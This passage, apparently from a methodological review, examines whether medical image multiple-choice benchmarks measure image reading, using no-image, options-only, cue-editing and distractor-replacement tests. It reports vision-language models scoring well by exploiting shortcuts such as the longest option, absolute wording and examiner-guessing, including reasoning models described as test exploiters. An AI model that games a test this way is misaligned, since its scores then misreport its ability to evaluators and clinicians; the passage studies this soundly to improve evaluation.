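|---|---|---|---|
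| Text sufficient, or text and image both needed (146) | Off | 120 | 122 |
| Text sufficient, or text and image both needed (146) | On | 118 | 123 |
| Mainly dependent on the image (140) | Off | 60 | 101 |
| Mainly dependent on the image (140) | On | 76 | 103 |

In the first group, the image added at most five correct answers, although the researchers had judged that 131 of the 146 questions needed it. They were asking what a person needs to determine the answer reliably, but a solver can often choose the right option with less information.

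Reasoning made little difference to the full-input scores, but it added 16 correct answers on the image-dependent questions when the image was missing. More reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5.6 answer from the text, so when a newer model with longer reasoning scores higher on an old benchmark, some of the gain may come from the text rather than the images.

With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 got 67.8% of all the image questions right without the images. Human candidates, who had the images, averaged 70.1% on the 252 questions for which the researchers could match published responses.

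### Later models

Most published no-image results are for superseded models, but the pattern holds in the available 2026 results. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced the images in its benchmark with blank ones. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 72.0% to 54.9%, GPT-5 mini's from 67.7% to 50.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 57.3% to 43.3%, so each model kept about three quarters of its original score.

*PathoJev* (2026) tested two sizes of a model built for pathology. On PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue images, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.6% with the images and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 95.1%. Without the images, the smaller one dropped to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%. Two models with almost the same score can differ greatly in how well they answer from the text alone, so a developer can't assume that a no-image result for one model applies to its successor.

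*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) ran a related test on models of late 2026. It removed only the lesion from each image and asked the models to describe any abnormal findings, with no options to choose from. GPT-6 Astra reported the finding in 83.3% of the original images and 47.2% of the edited ones. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 86.1% to 52.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon from 69.4% to 38.9%. All three responded to the lesion, but they often reported it after it had been removed. They can't have been eliminating options from a printed list, though the rest of the image may still have held clues.

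### Where the right answers come from

A correct answer without the image could come from elimination or from other sources, such as the patient history. *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions* found no significant difference in accuracy between the full questions and the text alone on a set of medical-school questions. Accuracy fell significantly when the models didn't get the case description. However, history can't explain much of the result on the 175 NEJM items, because those stems contain hardly any.

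Memorization could explain some of it, since NEJM questions have been public for years. Pokrywka and colleagues checked for this by asking models to pick the original wording of a question from among paraphrases. They judged the contamination negligible, but the GPT model they checked was GPT-5.4 nano, not GPT-5.6.

Base rates, meaning how often each answer is correct across the set, can also produce high scores. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about brain MRI scans, includes a baseline that gives the most common answer for each type of question. It scores 49.4% on the closed questions without using the scans, while two clinicians who saw the scans averaged 48.9%. In the radiograph study by Lotfinia and colleagues, a text-only medical model scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present. The model answered yes to nearly every question, and always answering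 yes would have scored 100%.

A no-image score combines all of these. Separating them takes further tests, so Wang and colleagues audit their questions under four input conditions.

The test is also limited in what it can show about how the model behaves when the image is present. If the radiologist from the pneumothorax example had to answer by phone, they might well pick option C from the wording, like the colleague. That wouldn't mean the radiologist ignores films when they are available. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise argues that a model's output alone can't show whether the model used an image it was given, so comparing that output with a no-image answer is only a proxy.

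A model can answer many questions correctly without the image and still use the image when it has one. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers when Lotfinia and colleagues removed the radiographs, but it changed 48.4% of its correct answers when they gave it another patient's radiograph for which the opposite answer was correct. On the Spanish examination in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), the image can change 13% to 20% of the answers even though accuracy barely changes. Asadi and colleagues likewise "do not claim that models never use images".

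A large drop, on the other hand, does not prove recognition. The student in the doorway would also lose marks without the image, which is needed at least to see that it shows lungs.

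## Showing the model only the answer options

A tester can find out how much of a no-image score comes from the answer options by withholding the question stem as well as the image. In this options-only test, the model gets just the options and has to pick one.

It should be impossible to identify the correct answer to a well-written item from its options alone. Someone who sees only the five options of the pneumothorax item has no medical reason to prefer any of them, since all five are real conditions and nothing is known about the patient. But the extra detail in option C would tempt anyone who has taken many exams.

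The tester compares the model's score with chance, which is the average of 1/k across items, where k is the number of options in each item. A rule such as "always choose the longest option" is a useful second baseline and needs no model.

There is little point in hiding that the question is missing, because its absence is obvious from the prompt. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) told their models that the question was missing and asked them to use "any strategy necessary". When they used a standard exam prompt instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on school science questions fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. They attributed such drops mainly to models declining to answer.

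A score well above chance means that the options themselves contain cues to the correct answer. A score near chance is weaker evidence that they don't, because the model may have failed to use a cue that another solver would use.

### Cues in the options

Wang and colleagues screened medical image questions for a long list of option cues. These are the main ones, with invented examples:

- The correct option is longer or more specific than the others. A question about a chest CT offers "Thymoma", "Lymphoma", "Goitre" and "Mature teratoma containing fat and calcification". The last one reads as if somebody wrote it while looking at the scan.
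- A distractor contains an absolute word, such as "always", "never" or "only". Under a photograph of a melanoma, the options include "It never spreads beyond the skin" and "It occurs only in older people". Medicine has few rules without exceptions, so a solver can cross out both without looking at the photograph.
- The options are of different types. The stem asks which organism caused the infection on a slide, and the options are "Candida albicans", "Psoriasis", "Contact dermatitis" and "Penicillin allergy". Only the first is an organism.
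- One option is the odd one out. If the options are four skin cancers and ringworm, a solver might suspect that the answer is ringworm and that the cancers are there to mislead. This cue is unreliable, since ringworm could also be a careless distractor.
- An option repeats a word from the stem. The stem describes a retired shipyard worker who handled asbestos, and one option is "Asbestosis".
- Only the correct option mentions a place, a direction or a route. A question about treatment offers "Observation", "Antibiotics", "Surgery" and "Drainage through a catheter under ultrasound guidance". Wang and colleagues call this a spatial or prepositional cue, and it often comes with extra length.

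An options-only test can miss cues that depend on the stem, such as a word that appears in both the stem and an option, or the fact that the question asks for an organism. A no-image test may pick up these cues. In the asbestos example, the shared word is also a legitimate clinical clue.

The length cue can arise even when question writers are careful. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MedThinkVQA, a set of five-option diagnosis questions built from Eurorad, an online collection of radiology teaching cases. In over half of the draft items, the correct answer was the longest option. The researchers suggest that people describe the patient's actual diagnosis in detail and the alternatives in general terms. Models scored 5 to 10 points higher on these items, so the researchers removed some of them to reduce the bias.

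### Four ways of presenting the same questions

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published an audit of 7,706 medical image questions from six sets: the NEJM Image Challenge, the JAMA Clinical Challenge, MedXpertQA-MM, MedThinkVQA, image questions from the AMBOSS question bank, and MMMU-HM, the health and medicine part of the college-level test MMMU.

They presented every question in four ways. The table gives the average accuracy of 13 configurations of open models from the MedGemma and Qwen families, along with the scores of GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the audit. A configuration is a model in a particular mode, such as with extended reasoning switched on. Random guessing would average 22.1%.

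| Input | Open models, average | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.71% | 32.1% |
| Options and image | 43.84% | 52.3% |
| Options and stem (no-image test) | 53.96% | 61.6% |
| Options, stem and image (full input) | 62.63% | 73.3% |

The open models scored 7.6 points above chance when shown only the options, so the options contain some clues to the answer. Adding the stem raised the average by another 24.3 points, so the stem helps much more.

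The image added 14.1 points without the stem but only 8.7 with it. This suggests that the stem and the image overlap, and that either one is enough to answer some of the questions.

When the options are five diseases, a model can guess that the question asks for the diagnosis, so removing the stem does little harm unless the stem contains history. This helps explain the score with options and image. That score isn't a pure measure of recognition, because the student in the doorway would get the pneumothorax item right in this condition too.

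The published averages for the open models don't match the individual results. Wang and colleagues list 13 open models, whose full-input scores average 52.4% instead of the published 62.63%. The other averages are also lower than published, at 46.5% without the image, 37.5% with the image and options, and 27.7% with the options only. The published averages may include a different mix of reasoning modes. The pattern is much the same either way. Without the image, the models keep 86% of their full-input accuracy by the published averages and 89% by the individual results.

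One model, MedGemma 27B, scored 18.6% with the options only, which is below chance. The audit counts an answer as wrong if the scoring software can't read it, so this model may have declined to choose or replied in the wrong format on some questions.

### Training a model to guess

Ordinary models are not specifically trained to answer without seeing the question. To test how well a model with such training could answer from the options alone, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 485,000 training records that contained options but no stems or images. They also gave it facts computed from the options, such as which was longest and which contained absolute words.

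They then tested this guesser on 3,743 questions held out of its training. The table compares the guesser's score with chance and with how often the correct option is longer than every other option.

| Question set | Chance | Correct option is the single longest | Trained options-only guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedThinkVQA | 20.0% | 38.5% | 57.8% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 25.0% | 32.1% | 51.7% |
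| NEJM Image Challenge | 20.0% | 22.3% | 34.5% |
| MMMU-HM | 26.0% | 15.1% | 33.9% |
| AMBOSS | 17.2% | 13.3% | 33.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20.0% | 14.8% | 26.5% |
| All six | 22.1% | 21.6% | 38.1% |

The guesser beat chance on every set. It did best on MedThinkVQA and JAMA, where the correct option most often stands out by its length. It beat chance by only 6.5 points on MedXpertQA-MM.

The guesser also received the name of the dataset that each question came from. The name is the same for every question in a dataset, so it can't identify the right option by itself, but the guesser can use it to choose a strategy. For example, favouring the longest option helps on MedThinkVQA but not on MedXpertQA-MM. A model that sees only the options, without the dataset name, might therefore do worse.

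When Yao and colleagues tested leading models on the full MedThinkVQA set with images and histories, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 57.2%. The guesser matched that score without seeing either. The comparison favors the guesser, which had trained on thousands of MedThinkVQA cases, including what appears to be half of the 720 test questions (its score comes from the other half). Still, a model can score 57% on this test without seeing any images.

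The gap can't be explained by the guesser learning to recognise the style of distractors written by a language model. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to fill in missing distractors, but only in the training cases. For the test questions, they started from cases in which the radiologists had listed at least five possible diagnoses, then deleted surplus ones, preferring to keep wrong diagnoses that another model, o4-mini, had chosen. A guesser that had learned to spot GPT-5.2's distractors would therefore gain nothing from this on the test.

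Option length explains part of the guesser's advantage over chance. Choosing the longest option would score at least 38.5%, about halfway between chance and the guesser's score. The audit doesn't break down the rest. The guesser may have learned which diseases tend to be the subject of a teaching case and which tend to appear only as alternatives.

Yao and colleagues tried hard to prevent this kind of success. They removed 1,254 cases that text-only models could solve, and describe accuracy on the finished test as nearly random when the images are missing. But they removed a case only if all four models in a round of filtering answered it correctly, so a case that three of them solved could stay in. Filtering also misses any cues that the filtering models can't exploit, and the guesser evidently used some of these.

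### Changing the cue and nothing else

A cue in a question shows only that a solver could use it. To test whether models do, Wang and colleagues paired original questions with copies that changed the cue but kept the medical content the same. They had GPT-5.4 write the edits and rejected any that changed the correct answer or made a second option correct. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version.

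For the length cue, they lengthened one or two distractors until at least one was longer than the correct option. In the pneumothorax item, "Hiatus hernia" might become "Hiatus hernia, with part of the stomach displaced above the diaphragm", which only adds what the diagnosis already implies. For absolute wording, they replaced the conspicuous claim with a less sweeping one that was still wrong. For spatial cues, they mostly rephrased distractors to resemble the correct option, for example by changing "chest radiograph" to "radiograph of the chest".

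| Cue | Pairs | Average change in accuracy | GPT-5.4's change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest option is correct | 306 | −6.58 points | −1.8 points |
| Spatial or prepositional wording | 101 | −4.77 points | −0.5 points |
| Absolute or conspicuous distractor | 101 | −3.50 points | −1.4 points |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between length and accuracy. Questions with a long correct option may be easier, perhaps because they are about diseases with a distinctive appearance. In a matched pair, the disease, the image and the stem stay the same, so such differences can't explain the drop.

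After the editing, the models chose the lengthened distractors 9.47 points more often and the untouched ones 2.87 points less often. If the editing had made the questions harder in some general way, for example by making them clumsier to read, the models should have chosen all the distractors more often.

Models might also choose a lengthened distractor because the extra words make it sound more medically convincing. Wang and colleagues checked this by shortening the correct option and leaving the distractors unchanged. In an options-only test, models then chose the correct option 6.79 points less often. The difference was only 0.27 points on 21 items where the attempted shortening had not changed the text, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the larger drop.

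The evidence for the other two cues is weaker. Only 46 of the 101 spatial pairs differed only in their distractors, and in those the models chose the edited distractor 2.63 points more often. The increase for absolute wording was 4.07 points, and the results varied a lot between models. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions across the three groups. They judged 142 valid and had minor concerns about the other eight.

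The length edits make a wrong option the longest, which reverses the cue rather than just removing it. The 6.58 points therefore include both the loss of a helpful cue and the effect of a misleading one, so the original cue probably added less than 6.58 points to the score.

Option length has an even smaller effect on the score for a whole benchmark. The correct option is the single longest in 21.6% of the audited questions. If accuracy on all of these fell by 6.58 points, the overall score would fall by about 1.4 points. Length can greatly help a guesser trained to use it, but it explains little of the 54% that ordinary open models score without the image.

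Models also differed widely. Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7 points on the length pairs and MedGemma 27B lost 9.3, while GPT-5.4's losses on all three cues were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.4, lost 6.3 points on the length pairs, so a tester who switches to a cheaper version of a model should repeat the test.

### Cues in the image and the history

Wang and colleagues applied the same method to marks on the images. Medical images often carry arrows or circles added to point out the finding, so a solver may not have to search for it. When the researchers erased these marks from the images of 200 questions, Qwen3.5-35B lost 3.75 points and GPT-5.4 mini lost 3.55, but GPT-5.4 and MedGemma 27B lost only 0.05 each.

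This experiment also shows why a model's mention of a cue is poor evidence that its accuracy depends on the cue. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, found that the two MedGemma models mentioned or relied on the marks in about 41% of their explanations. Yet their average accuracy rose by 0.23 points when the marks were removed.

In another 302 questions, the researchers deleted or neutralised social details in the stem, such as the patient's occupation, ethnicity or housing. The Qwen3.5 models lost 1.29 points on average, and the averages for the other model families changed by less than 0.3 points. We can't conclude much about patient histories in general from this, because the researchers chose details that weren't needed for the answer. They would have had to exclude the shipyard worker's asbestos exposure from this test, for instance.

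The audit found 65 cases in which text inside the image named the answer or strongly hinted at it, and nine others in which a device or material from earlier treatment did the same. Wang and colleagues used these findings to assemble MedQA-MM, a harder set of 1,000 questions.

### When success without the question reflects knowledge

Editing the options had little effect on GPT-5.4, yet it had the highest options-only score of any untrained model in the audit, so it presumably had some other way of choosing. Balepur and colleagues argue that a model can succeed without seeing the question by using the knowledge the question was meant to test.

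In one study, 12 language models were given only the answer options from three text benchmarks: ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%. Extended reasoning improved options-only accuracy in just 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, so this skill isn't limited to reasoning models.

The researchers then read 180 explanations that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B had written while answering ARC items, and sorted them by strategy. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options, looked for patterns among them or tried to work out the missing question.

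For example, given the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", a model inferred that the question probably asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. When models guessed the question, their guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly.

Other correct answers relied on weaker reasoning. One item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

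A model's explanation may not describe how it chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks for this. In one, they planted oddities, such as a duplicate option, to see whether the models mentioned them or changed their answers. The explanations passed the checks, but the researchers still treat them only as "soft evidence".

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) judge the same behaviour more harshly. They hid the stems of text-only medical questions from MedQA (US licensing questions), MedMCQA (Indian entrance examinations) and the medical parts of MMLU. With four options, chance is 25%. GPT-5-mini averaged 45.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.3% and GPT-OSS-120B 41.3%, close to GPT-5.6's 42.9% on text-only questions from the Polish specialist examinations.

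Cocchieri and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options", which became the right answer. GPT-5-mini's score fell to 5.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 2.2% and GPT-OSS-120B's to 16.0%. They conclude that the earlier scores came from fragile statistical shortcuts rather than medical reasoning.

The result is inconclusive because a knowledgeable solver would fail in the same way. Without "trees", the remaining options in the list above, "oil", "coal" and "aluminum", don't suggest a question about renewable resources, so the solver has no reason to answer "none". When Cocchieri and colleagues kept the correct option and changed the format in other ways, for example by asking for the three wrong options, average accuracy stayed between about 37% and 46%.

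### Does the defence hold for image questions?

The defence works for a text exam because the exam is meant to measure knowledge. A student who crosses out a false statement about the kidney has shown some knowledge of the kidney, even without seeing the question. An image question is usually also meant to measure the ability to interpret the image, and none of the strategies that Balepur and colleagues describe involves looking at an image.

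In the Polish item about bleeding inside the skull, for example, a model that picks out the false statement without the CT scan has used real medical knowledge, so it would be unfair to call this a trick. But its answer is no evidence that it can find a haematoma on a scan, so this defence doesn't make the score a better measure of recognition.

The defence is also less likely to apply when the options are diagnoses. A solver can reject "spiders eat grass" because it is false, but can't judge "pneumothorax" true or false without a patient. Working out the missing question doesn't help much either, because it is almost certainly "What is the diagnosis?", which leaves all five options open. If a model beats chance on such a list, the wording of the options, their base rates or memorisation seem likelier explanations than skilled reasoning. This is an inference, since Balepur and colleagues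 studied only text questions.

The colleague on the phone is a middle case. They ruled out options by guessing what an examiner would ask, which takes some knowledge of both medicine and exams. A model could reason the same way from the options alone, and its explanation might sound thoroughly clinical.

A tester can learn more by reporting options-only scores separately for items whose options are statements and items whose options are diagnoses. A high score on the statements may mean that the items test knowledge that doesn't depend on the image. Rewording the distractors won't fix that, because a reworded false statement is still false. A high score on the diagnoses more likely reflects how the options were chosen or written.

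## Replacing the wrong options

An options-only score shows how much a model can get from the list of options alone. It doesn't show how much the list matters when the model also has the image. To test that, a tester can keep the image and the stem, change the options, and see whether the model still answers correctly.

Researchers have tried shuffling the options, replacing wrong options with options from unrelated questions, replacing one wrong option with "Unknown", and replacing the correct option with "none of the above", which then becomes the right answer.

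### What each way of answering predicts

| How the solver answers | Options shuffled | Distractors made irrelevant | One distractor becomes "Unknown" | Correct option becomes "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | No change | No change | No change | Chooses "none of the above" |
| Text elimination | No change | Score rises if the text gives grounds to reject the new options, falls if the clues lay in the old ones | Score rises a little | Chooses "none of the above" if it can reject every distractor, otherwise picks one that is left |
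| Coarse visual elimination | No change | Score rises | Score rises a little | Same as for text elimination |
| Memory of the item | Score falls if the solver remembers the letter, but not if it remembers the diagnosis | Score falls if the old options trigger the memory, but not if the stem or image does | Little change | Chooses "none of the above" if it notices that the remembered diagnosis is missing |

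The first three changes wouldn't affect the radiologist in the pneumothorax example, who made the diagnosis before reading the options. The student in the doorway relies entirely on the options, so replacing any other lung conditions on the list with a bunion and a cataract would make the choice easier.

"Unknown" has a milder effect. A solver that never picks it has one option fewer to choose from, so its guesses succeed more often.

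Irrelevant distractors therefore distinguish recognition from coarse visual elimination most clearly. But the table shows only expected tendencies, because a model may recognise the finding in one image and guess on the next.

### Shuffling the options

Gu and colleagues tried the first three changes on the 175 NEJM items that clinicians had judged unanswerable without the image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

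| Model and input | Original options | Shuffled | One "Unknown" | 1 replaced | 2 replaced | 3 replaced | 4 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no image | 37.7 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 33.1 | 29.2 | 24.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | 37.1 | 33.1 | 45.7 | 38.9 | 35.4 | 26.9 | 17.1 |
| o3, no image | 37.7 | 31.4 | 34.3 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 21.1 | 20.0 |
| o4-mini, no image | 33.7 | 33.7 | 42.3 | 36.6 | 32.6 | 24.6 | 17.1 |
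| GPT-4o, no image | 3.4 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, with image | 66.3 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 73.7 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image | 67.4 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 82.3 | 92.6 |
| o3, with image | 61.7 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini, with image | 58.9 | 55.4 | 61.1 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o, with image | 46.3 | 46.9 | 53.7 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 65.1 | 84.0 |

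GPT-4o refused most questions without the image, so its no-image scores reveal little about how it chooses.

Shuffling the options lowered the no-image scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 by 4 to 6 points and left o4-mini's unchanged. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the position of the options when they have no image. But in their four printed sample items, the original options are in alphabetical order. If the whole set is like this, the item writers could not have favoured a position. Shuffling would still lower the score of a model that remembers the letters of published answers.

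Chance could also explain the drops. A score near 38% on 175 items has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the difference between two such scores from separate sets of items has a standard error of about 5 points. These models answered the same items both times, which should reduce the error by an amount that depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The drops are hardly larger than the 4.6-point rise in GPT-5's score after shuffling with the image, which Gu and colleagues accept may be random variation.

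A much bigger test on photographs of plants shows why one shuffle isn't enough. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) asked eight open models to identify diseases, pests, species and ripeness in 9,161 images. Seven of the models answered every question with the options in five random orders. Each model's total score had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points, but the models gave the same answer in all five orders on only 27% to 64% of the questions.

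Answers also changed when the researchers reran the questions with different random seeds, so order doesn't explain all of that instability. A tester should shuffle the options several times, and also repeat the original order to measure how much the answers vary without shuffling.

### Swapping in options from other cases

In the replacement test, Gu and colleagues took the new distractors from other questions in the same dataset. They call these options irrelevant, but each is still a possible answer to some other NEJM question. They also shuffled the options in these runs, so the score from shuffling alone is a fairer baseline than the original score.

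GPT-5's score with the image rose from 66.3% on the original items to 90.9% when all four wrong options were replaced. Compared with the shuffled baseline of 70.9%, the rise is 20 points, or 35 more correct answers. If GPT-5 had recognised the deciding finding in those 35 images, it should have picked the right diagnosis from the original options too.

The likely explanation is that the model identifies only coarse features of the image. Four options from randomly chosen cases will mostly concern other parts of the body, so a model that can identify only a rash in the photograph may be able to reject them all. In some cases the model may extract more detail, such as enough to narrow the diagnosis to two similar diseases. Either way, when the wrong options are easy to reject, the model can choose the correct answer without determining the diagnosis from the image.

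The rise shows how much a score depends on the distractors. GPT-4o got 84.0% with four irrelevant distractors, higher than any model's score on the original items. The gap between the best and worst models also shrank from 21 points to 9, so a benchmark with easy distractors can make a weak model look almost as good as a strong one. The rise doesn't show that GPT-5 answered the original questions by elimination, because the original distractors were harder to reject.

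The no-image test would not detect this problem. With four irrelevant distractors, GPT-5 scored 20% without the image, exactly chance, and 90.9% with it. A tester with only those two scores would conclude that the questions test image reading extremely well, although many may require only a quick look at the image.

Without the image, a stem such as "What is the diagnosis?" gives no reason to reject even irrelevant options, which helps explain the fall from 37.7% to 20.0%. The fall also suggests that the useful information was in the combination of options rather than in the wording of the correct option, which hadn't changed.

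GPT-5 may have used the relations among the original options. Item writers choose distractors that resemble the answer, so the answer may be the diagnosis that best explains why the others are on the list. In the dermatomyositis item, for example, all four distractors can affect the skin, as dermatomyositis does.

The other possibility is memory, since seeing the same five diagnoses together might bring back the published answer. Each replacement would weaken that reminder.

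A tester could distinguish elimination from memorization by asking a doctor to write new wrong options that resemble the answer as closely as the old ones did. If the score without the image stays high, the relations among the options probably explain it. If the score falls, memorization becomes more likely.

Gu and colleagues report a consistent drop across all models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored slightly higher with one wrong option replaced than on the original items. A few of the published percentages, such as 24.27%, don't match any whole number of right answers out of 175, so small differences in this table deserve little weight.

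### Does "Unknown" reveal elimination?

Gu and colleagues replaced one distractor with "Unknown" and reported gains of 5 to 8 points across all models. They concluded that the models treat "Unknown" as a weak distractor rather than a way to abstain, and that this points to answering by elimination.

Their table only partly supports this. With the image, all five models improved by 2 to 7 points. Without it, o3 fell from 37.71% to 34.28%, while the other four gained 1 to 9 points.

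Chance could again explain the smaller changes. GPT-5's gain without the image was nine right answers. That would be the net result if 25 answers changed from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong, and random variation could easily produce such a split.

Even a real gain wouldn't show that a model eliminates diagnoses, since a blind guesser that never picks "Unknown" also improves, from 20% to 25%. Suppose GPT-5 answers by a vague sense of familiarity and rules out no diagnoses. If the answers that used to go to the replaced distractor spread over the remaining diagnoses in proportion to their popularity, its score would rise from 37.7% to 44.7%. It actually rose to 42.9%. The result therefore suggests that the models mostly ignored "Unknown", but it is little evidence of how they treated the real diagnoses.

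The dermatomyositis item even provides evidence against elimination. When "Unknown" replaced carcinoid syndrome in the no-image test, GPT-5 switched from the correct answer to porphyria. If it had already ruled out porphyria, it would have had no reason to switch, though a single answer may be a fluke.

The scoring is also inconsistent. When the image is missing, "Unknown" is arguably the best answer, and the printed examples mark it as correct. But the table is scored with the original diagnosis as the correct answer, so a model that chooses "Unknown" loses the mark. This might be why o3's score fell. A tester should report how often each model picks "Unknown" as well as its accuracy.

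Ranario and colleagues did this in the plant study for a similar option, "I don't know". It made up at most 8.4% of any model's answers, and each model chose it about as often when the right answer was missing as when it was listed. Removing it still changed accuracy by up to 2.7 points in either direction, so adding such an option can affect a score even when models rarely choose it.

### "None of the above" and the sound eliminator

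Suppose "none of the above" replaces the pneumothorax in the example item. The radiologist sees the collapsed lung, doesn't find it among the options and picks "none of the above". The junior doctor, who missed the collapsed lung, rules out all four distractors and picks it too. Even the student in the doorway answers correctly, because none of the remaining diagnoses concerns the lungs.

A solver that eliminates options soundly should pass this test. A solver fails if it compares the options and picks the least unlikely one, without having grounds to reject it. A low score suggests that the model hadn't ruled out the distractors, but a high score doesn't prove recognition. Wang and colleagues add that a solver can guess "none of the above" just because the other options look implausible.

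The design also has to stop a model from scoring well by always choosing the new option. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) handled this well in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, which tested 27 language models on 15 text benchmarks and also compared answers given with and without options. They replaced the correct option with "none of the above" in 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options per question, and replaced a random distractor in the rest. They worded the new option "No other option is correct" because they shuffled the options.

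When the models were given only the answer options, reasoning models beat the others by 12.6 points in the ordinary format. Adding "none of the above" as an option cut that lead to 5.3 points. The reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct in only about 25% of cases, and in their written reasoning they often treated the task as a trick question. Part of the drop therefore reflects their guesses about what the examiner wanted.

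In another test, reasoning models first answered each question without options, then saw a list that included "none of the above" and could reason again. Most scored 2 to 15 points lower than when they had the ordinary options from the start. Raman and colleagues take this as evidence that the models exploit the presence of the correct option.

A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above" in 58% of the cases where it was correct and in only 6% of the others. The model seems to often settle for the closest listed answer. Raman and colleagues say that most reasoning models follow the same pattern, but QwQ-32B chose "none of the above" in only 36% of the cases where it was correct, and nearly four in five of its "none of the above" answers were wrong.

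### The same test on images

The early medical versions made "none of the above" the correct answer to every question. *Hallucination Benchmark in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Wu, Kim and Wu, 2024) did this with 1,000 questions. GPT-4 Turbo with vision scored 44.4%, the general-purpose model LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 30.4%, and the larger LLaVA-v1.5-13B scored 8.7%. The two LLaVA models probably differ more in how readily they pick this option than in how well they interpret the images.

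*MedVH* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) provides clearer evidence of such a habit. LLaVA had the highest score of six models on the "none of the above" questions, 47.8%, but scored only 28.0% on ordinary versions with a correct diagnosis among the options. CheXagent, a model built for chest radiographs, scored 25.8% on the "none of the above" questions and 45.8% on the ordinary versions. The researchers attribute LLaVA's lead to its tendency to choose "none of the above". Its score also improved in two other tasks when they changed the wording of the correct option to that phrase.

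These models are long out of date, but newer ones also have trouble reporting that nothing fits. *MedObvious* (2026) asks models to find the odd one out in a grid of medical images, and some grids have no odd one out. GPT-5 nano scored 73.1% on the grids with an odd image and 14.8% on those without. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74.1% and 26.3%. Averaging the two scores would hide most of this difference.

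The plant study has the best design. It varied both the distractors and whether the correct answer appeared. Ranario and colleagues used either plausible distractors from the same dataset, such as other diseases of the same crop, or less plausible ones from other datasets, such as diseases of a different crop. They left the correct answer out of 30% of the questions, so that "none of the above" was right. The table shows results for four of the models.

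| Model | Chose "none" when the answer was missing, plausible distractors | Same, implausible distractors | Chose the right answer when it was listed, plausible distractors | Same, implausible distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% | 62.3% | 49.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.1% | 57.2% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 62.4% | 76.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.2% | 66.5% | 31.4% | 29.8% |

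With implausible distractors, these models chose "none of the above" more often, both when the correct answer was missing and when it was there. Ranario and colleagues conclude that the models rejected the list more readily without becoming better at telling when to reject it.

When the right answer was listed, implausible distractors raised scores by at most 4 points, whereas irrelevant ones had raised every model's full-input score on the NEJM items by at least 23 points. "None of the above" may be part of the reason. When it is an option, a solver who has ruled out every distractor still has to judge whether the remaining diagnosis fits the image. The gap may also have other causes, since the models were weaker and a disease of another crop may look much like the right one. A tester could check the effect of "none of the above" by running the irrelevant-distractor test on the same medical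 images with and without it.

The total score also depends on how often the answer is missing. If this happens in a share q of the questions, then:

Accuracy = q × (accuracy when the answer is missing) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when it is listed)

Muse-Glimmer-30B readily chooses "none of the above", so it would rank first on the implausible version with q at 50% but fourth with q at 10%. Reporting the two accuracies separately avoids making the ranking depend on q.

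### "No pathology seen"

An option such as "normal chest" is hard to eliminate without finding something abnormal, so it makes a demanding distractor.

*RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, tests the distractor "no pathology seen" by including it in none, 30% or all of the multiple-choice questions about disease. The other distractors are diseases of the same body region, so a solver can't rule them out by recognising the organ.

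| Model | In no questions | In 30% of questions | In all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 60.9% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 59.2% | 54.9% | 49.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (general) | 45.0% | 44.7% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 40.5% | 40.3% | 42.6% |

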